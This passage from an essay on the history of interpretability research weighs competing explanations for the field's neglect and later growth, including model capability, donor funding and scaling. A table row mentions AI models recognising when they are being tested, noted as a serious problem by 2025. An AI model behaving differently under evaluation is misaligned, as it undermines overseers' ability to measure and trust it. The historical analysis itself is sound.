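| Lack of capable models | After models improve | Interest rose as transformers began to top the rankings, around 2018 |
| Needlessness | When trial and error is no longer enough | The field grew well before 2025, when models' recognition of tests became a serious practical problem |
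| Over-investment | Faster than its results justify, then more slowly | Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders in 2025, but funders announced new interpretability grants in 2026 |

The record gives the least support to the simple explanation that safety donors ended the neglect. Olah wrote *Interpretability* (2021), the part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals that asked for such work. The donor was adopting an existing research programme and asking its best-known advocate to describe it. Grants may still have sped up the field's growth afterwards.

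The prediction about better methods is complicated too, because scaling may partly explain the apparent breakthrough with sparse autoencoders. Segerie recalls that friends of his had tried the underlying idea earlier, apparently without success, and he suspects that computing power made the difference.

Between 2018 and 2023, transformers spread, language models became much more capable, conferences opened new tracks and safety donors began to pay for research on internals. Any of these changes could have brought people into the field, and they happened too close together to separate their effects by date alone. The years from 2012 to 2017 are more informative because image classifiers had become capable, but the conference tracks and most of the safety money did not yet exist. Researchers studied internals in those years, mostly through visualisations, saliency maps and early probes, but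 there was no sustained search for circuits. This counts against the idea that capable models were enough by themselves. Bad incentives could explain the lack of a search, but so could the difficulty of the problem and the lack of good tools.
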